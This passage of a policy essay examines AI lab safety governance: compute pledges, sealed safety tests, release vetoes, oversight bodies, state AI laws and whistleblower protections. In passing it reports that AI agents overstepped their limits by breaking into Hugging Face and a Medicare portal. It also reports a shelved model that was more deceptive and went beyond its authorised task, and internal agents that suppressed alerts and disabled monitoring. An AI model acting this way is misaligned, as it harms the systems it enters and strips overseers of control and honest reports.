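The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI. In it, the company said it expected many teams to contribute, so the 20% was never clearly one team's budget. But OpenAI also described the new work as additional to its efforts to make current products such as ChatGPT safe, whereas Altman counted safety efforts of every kind in his post. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to computing needs. If every kind of safety effort counts, OpenAI might meet much of the pledge through that monitoring, without running any superalignment experiments.

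The timing was also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team which of several schedules applied to the promise.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

If the team received 2 units in the first year, OpenAI was far behind under the first two interpretations and ahead under the last. The team it announced no longer exists, but the four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim to be on schedule.

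A separate account would have settled most of this. OpenAI would have had to state the total in chip-hours, the schedule and the kinds of work that counted. If it owed 20 million chip-hours over four years, in equal instalments of 1.25 million a quarter, the team should have received 3.75 million after three quarters. If the team had received 300,000, the account would have shown 3.45 million owing, and an auditor could have checked the entries against the job logs and the cloud provider's bills.

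An account like this only reveals a shortage. To prevent one, OpenAI would also have had to give up control of the chips, for example by letting the safety team decide which jobs ran on a fixed set of machines. Executives would then have needed the team's permission to use those machines for a product launch. Some chips would sit idle at times, and lending them out would avoid waste. But the safety team should have to approve any loan and be able to recall it, since Alameda's debt to FTX was also, on paper, a loan.

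### Who holds the tests?

The people who build a model can spoil a safety test without meaning to, either by letting its questions into the training data or by using it too often. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the lab tests ten unsafe versions and releases whichever passes, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

(This treats the ten results as independent, which overstates the problem if the versions are very similar.)

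The usual remedy is to have two sets of test questions. The model's developers use one set freely while they work. Someone else writes the other set, keeps it secret, decides how to grade it and uses it once, at the end. A bare "fail" doesn't help the developers fix anything, so whoever wrote the secret set may have to reveal some of the questions afterwards and write new ones.

A dispute in January 2025 showed why it matters who holds a test's questions. The research group Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for its mathematics test, FrontierMath, and could see most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, but Epoch's real protection was a further set of problems that OpenAI hadn't seen. FrontierMath measures mathematical ability rather than danger, but a lab has at least as much reason to want a good score on a safety test that decides whether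 it can release a model.

A sealed test can still check for the wrong problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how the company let some staff use a model built for long-running tasks, which then misbehaved in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to improve both the model and the tests, added monitoring and restored limited access. That was sensible, but if builders learn from the same failures that the new tests cover, a pass mainly shows that they fixed the problems they already knew about. Testers who hadn't worked on the model might think of other problems.

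### Who can stop a release?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October and use in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short in staying within its authorised task and telling users what work it had done. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was also more deceptive. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that it went beyond its instructions without checking back.

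OpenAI gave up a major launch shortly before its annual developer conference, which is good evidence that its safety tests can affect a release. It's weaker evidence that its safety staff can overrule its executives, because OpenAI did not say who made the decision or whether anyone had argued for launching. The circumstances also favoured caution. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so it already had a new model to sell. Its agents had got into Australia's Medicare portal in June and Hugging Face in July, and Altman had just called for the industry to slow down. Releasing a more deceptive model that month would have been embarrassing. Holding back a model would be harder for a lab that was behind its competitors and had a worrying test result that no journalist knew about.

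On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said early evidence suggested that the upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra sixteen days later. Further tests may have been reassuring, or the safeguards may have been good enough, but an outsider would want to know who decided that and whether they could have blocked the release.

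An earlier safety check at OpenAI appears to have failed because people bypassed it. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 report in The Wall Street Journal, Altman told OpenAI's board in late 2022 that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for evidence and found that the panel had approved only one. Microsoft had also started testing GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and the independent directors heard about it from an employee in a hallway.

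A lab could make this sort of bypass much harder. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists approval by several people among the controls on access to unreleased model weights. A lab could control launches in the same way, so that nobody could release a model publicly without a digital signature from someone outside the product team. That person could refuse a launch, much as an outside custodian can refuse a payment.

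A lock on releases wouldn't cover what happens before them. OpenAI's framework applies to models it has released and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally, but the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. OpenAI did pause its largest planned reinforcement-learning run afterward, eWeek reports. It also moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

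On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that labs should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run. That would put a check at the training stage, where the danger arose. But the guidelines were only a first version, and safety documentation protects people only if whoever reads it can stop the training.

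### The bodies meant to stand apart

OpenAI and Anthropic both have bodies that are supposed to put safety ahead of profit. These bodies differ mainly in whether they can act directly or have to persuade someone else to act.

| Body | Who chooses its members | Main power | What outsiders can't easily confirm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leaders | Recommends whether a model is safe enough | How often leaders reject its advice |
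| The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | Can halt a release | Whether it has ever done so |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Elects and removes company directors | How it has used its influence over safety decisions |

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025, the Foundation's safety committee can require safeguards or stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board. But almost all of the Foundation's other directors did sit on that board at the time. The Foundation also owned about a quarter of the company, so it gained when the company did well. The chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he couldn't say whether the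 committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

The committee has a smaller role in changing the rules. Under OpenAI's framework, staff or executives can propose changes, and the company will present important ones to the committee "for oversight", then publish the reasons within 30 days. The framework doesn't require the committee to approve them. It also says OpenAI "may" ask outside experts to help judge risk, so the company doesn't have to.

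Anthropic announced its trust in September 2023. The company chose the first five trustees, who elect their successors and could have no financial stake in the company. The trust was to gain power over time until it could choose a majority of Anthropic's board. It can't directly veto a model, so a worried trustee would have to work through directors, which could take longer than a launch schedule allows. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent, and Anthropic didn't say in the announcement how large. The trust already existed when Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in early 2026. The trustees may have thought the change was right, but the trust doesn't guarantee that a pledge will survive.

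Even basic facts about internal safety teams can be hard to establish. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both could be describing the same reorganisation. An outsider would learn more from a list of who does this work, whom they report to and who sets their pay than from the team's name.

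### What a lab can't put in a separate account

A bitcoin is worth the same whether an exchange or a trustee holds the key, but an AI model's safety depends on how its builders train it, what tools they give it and how closely they watch it. OpenAI's superalignment team could have received all the computing time it was promised and still made no difference to the company's products if nobody used its results. Palazzolo reports in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* that Leike also complained that the team had too little say over the company's work.

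Separation can make that problem worse. Safety researchers who work apart from the builders may hear about a new model late, when it is expensive to change, and the builders may treat them as outsiders. After the team broke up, OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, takes the argument for this seriously but thinks critics have good reason to doubt that the new structure will give safety enough priority. Unlike a separate team, Boeing's in-house inspectors were close to the work, but they were not independent of the company.

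A lab can use different arrangements for different functions. Safety researchers can work alongside the builders every day while somebody outside the product team decides their pay and promotion. People who don't build models can control the sealed tests and hold the power to block a release. They will know less than the builders, so they need information that hasn't passed through management first. In 2022 OpenAI's directors had to rely on a hallway conversation, but the company has since agreed to one such channel, under which it must let Transluce's complete findings go to the Foundation's safety committee.

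## What must labs disclose, and who is protected for reporting?

Some of the labs' safety pledges are now legal duties. In California, a large lab must publish a safety framework, follow it and report the most serious incidents to the state. New York will require much the same from 1 January 2027, and the European Union has similar rules with far larger fines. But no chief executive has to certify that a lab's safety reports are accurate, as the head of a listed company must do for its accounts. California protects lab staff who raise concerns with the authorities, but its new law doesn't protect them for telling an outside evaluator.

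### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties fall on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million the year before. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. With each new model, a large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and it can publish these summaries in a system card.

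A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of risks from models its own staff use. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. This requirement is valuable because outsiders learn least about these models.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Legislators had first passed a tougher version. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that an audit requirement was dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry. The final version also cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A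 first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

Illinois then adopted the audit that New York had dropped. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act, including by keeping to its own framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the lab still chooses and pays its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did.

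The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Meta declined to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

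| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration from 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Must publish | Framework, and a report with each model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; under the code, summaries of safety documents where necessary |
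| Must file | Summaries of risks from internal use | Same, plus the names of major owners | Same as New York | Technical documents on request; under the code, the framework and a report on each model |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
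| Outside audit | No | No | Every year | No, though the code generally expects outside evaluators to test the riskiest models |

(All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.)

California and New York can fine large developers for missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of their own frameworks. Smaller developers of frontier models also have to report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the fines don't apply to them.

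For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the American fine of $1 million is 0.01% of revenue, whereas the EU's maximum would be $300 million. If a lab saves $10 million by skipping a promised test, the American fine alone won't deter it, even if it is certain to be caught, though the publicity might.

A lab can still rewrite its framework, but California requires it to publish any important change, with a justification, within 30 days. That makes it harder to weaken the framework unnoticed, though the wording seems to let a lab relax a rule first and explain the change up to a month later.

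### Would the Hugging Face break-in count as an incident?

Many people would call the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 a serious safety incident, but it may not have been a "critical safety incident" under SB 53, which recognises four kinds:

- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, and a person dies or suffers injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury
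- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

No reports describe deaths or injuries from the break-in, or damage near $1 billion, so only the last kind could plausibly apply. That kind excludes deception during a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's agents were being tested for hacking ability, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies. New York's definition is the same, and a shorter deadline won't help if the lab can reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report.

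The EU's code deals with hacking more directly, giving signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. It is less clear how this deadline applies to a model still in testing, because the Act mainly governs models that companies have put on the European market.

OpenAI announced the break-in itself on 21 July. A reporting duty matters more for incidents without an outside victim who might go public first.

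### How far is this from what a listed company discloses?

| What an American listed company must provide | Closest counterpart for an AI lab |
| --- | --- |
| Accounts that an independent auditor has checked | Illinois's audit from 2028; none in California or New York |
| Important dealings with related parties | None; New York and Illinois require some owners' names |
| Statements signed by the chief executive and chief financial officer | None; in Illinois the lead auditor signs |
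| Prompt notice of major events, usually within four business days | Incident reports, which go to regulators in confidence |

After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports personally. An officer who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. Stablecoin issuers will soon have a similar duty every month. The state AI laws fine the company, so an executive who approves a misleading safety report risks little personally under them.

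Suppose a lab's chief executive had to certify that the lab had run every test its framework required and reported every result. This wouldn't stop a determined liar, but an honest executive would probably want someone to check the list before signing. FTX's general counsel relied on what colleagues told him about the money.

Related-party disclosure would also be useful at labs, because a cloud provider may own part of the lab it supplies, and an evaluator may sell the lab's products, as Accenture does for Anthropic. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a privately held lab to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, but doesn't require it to describe its dealings with them.

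California, New York and Illinois ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. That would probably protect a statement like Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", which was defensible but not very informative.

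### Enforcement so far

The first public dispute over SB 53 was about the wording of a lab's own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model so good at hacking. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. A lab that writes and interprets its own framework can therefore defend itself by saying the wording was unclear.

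California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. His two main allegations are that OpenAI created a public nuisance (a legal term for conduct that endangers the public) by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that its promises about safety and security were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

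OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since the break-in, and to its stronger safeguards.

The nuisance claim is based on what OpenAI did and the deception claim on what it told people, so neither depends on a duty to file a report. California could have brought both before SB 53 existed. It may have chosen these claims for their remedies, since SB 53 allows only fines of up to $1 million per violation.

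Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, such as its October report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If candid reports become evidence in lawsuits, a lab's lawyers will advise it to publish less. That is a good argument for compulsory reporting, because a lab that must report can't protect itself by keeping quiet.

New York is preparing to enforce its law. Its Department of Financial Services has opened registration, and Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI unit to enforce it on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. But Congress could undo much of this. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft bill would override state AI laws, while giving AI companies a duty of care and the government the power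 to block releases.

### Insiders often know first

An accountant at Mt. Gox asked for a reconciliation that would have revealed the missing coins, and FTX paid six whistleblowers to settle their complaints privately. In a 2010 study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 17% and auditors 10%. Most of the employees who were publicly named said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

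Until 2024, people leaving OpenAI had a financial reason to keep quiet. In May that year, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had been asking them to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it and to keep the agreement itself secret. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

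Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never taken any back. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take them. He may have signed without reading closely, but staff had to take the terms seriously either way. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from the promise, unless the company had made the same promise in return.

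SB 53 now makes part of such an agreement illegal. A developer can't use a contract to stop "covered" employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and it can't punish them for doing so. Covered employees are those responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. If one shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

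A large developer must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and must update them every month on their reports. The complaints go each quarter to its officers and directors, except any who are accused of wrongdoing. An internal channel at FTX would have been useless if it led only to Bankman-Fried.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the law's protections "a more mixed picture" than they first appear. A product engineer who happens to learn of a faked test isn't a covered employee under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law should protect the engineer for reporting a breach of the law, but it may not protect them for reporting a danger that breaks no rule. A lab may break no rule if it runs a weak test and describes it honestly.

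New York's Act has no whistleblower section, so staff there depend on the state's general law. Illinois protects covered employees much as California does. The EU applies its whistleblower directive, which also covers contractors and sometimes protects people who go to the press.

### The three dismissed researchers

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

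ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which the company called a breach of trust. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him more details.

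Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI. In a joint letter, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals was discouraging staff from speaking freely.

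Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policy. A company can invite an evaluator in and still set sensible limits on what its staff send, and an employee may break those limits for a good reason, so both accounts could be largely true. But OpenAI could describe the kind of information involved without revealing it, and its refusal to be more specific makes its account harder to believe.

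SB 53 might not have helped the researchers even if they had told METR about a grave danger. Its new section protects covered employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, and METR is none of these. This gap will matter more as labs come to rely on embedded evaluators, who learn much of what isn't in the records by talking to staff. Lawmakers could add approved evaluators to the list. A lab could protect its staff sooner by promising in its agreement with an evaluator not to punish them for honest answers within the scope of the work.

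### Secrets, security and boilerplate

Labs have good reasons to keep some things secret, so the state laws let them redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The lab must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the original for five years, so an attorney general who suspects that the lab hid something embarrassing can ask for it.

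Boilerplate is harder to prevent. Listed companies often disclose risks so general that they could apply to any company. A lab could similarly promise to "take appropriate steps" if a model proves dangerous, and it would be hard to prove that the lab had broken that promise. Fining labs for breaching their own frameworks gives them more reason to write vaguely. To limit this, New York's Act requires a lab to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California requires only a description of its approach. New York's regulator can also consider requiring more information.

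AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable argument against setting technical standards, which could soon be out of date, but a weaker one against requiring a signature or a list of the tests a lab ran, since neither depends on how models work.

Confidential filing answers much of the objection about secrecy, because a regulator can read the reports without competitors seeing them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states use an existing platform for financial regulators to exchange such reports securely. But a confidential report can still be false, as Peregrine's daily filings were, and fewer people will read it than a public one.

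Labs will send California's emergency office summaries of their own assessments, but SB 53 gives the office no power to inspect the underlying evidence. Illinois will have an auditor who can see such evidence, but its Act entitles officials only to the redacted report, whereas a financial regulator would expect to see the full one.
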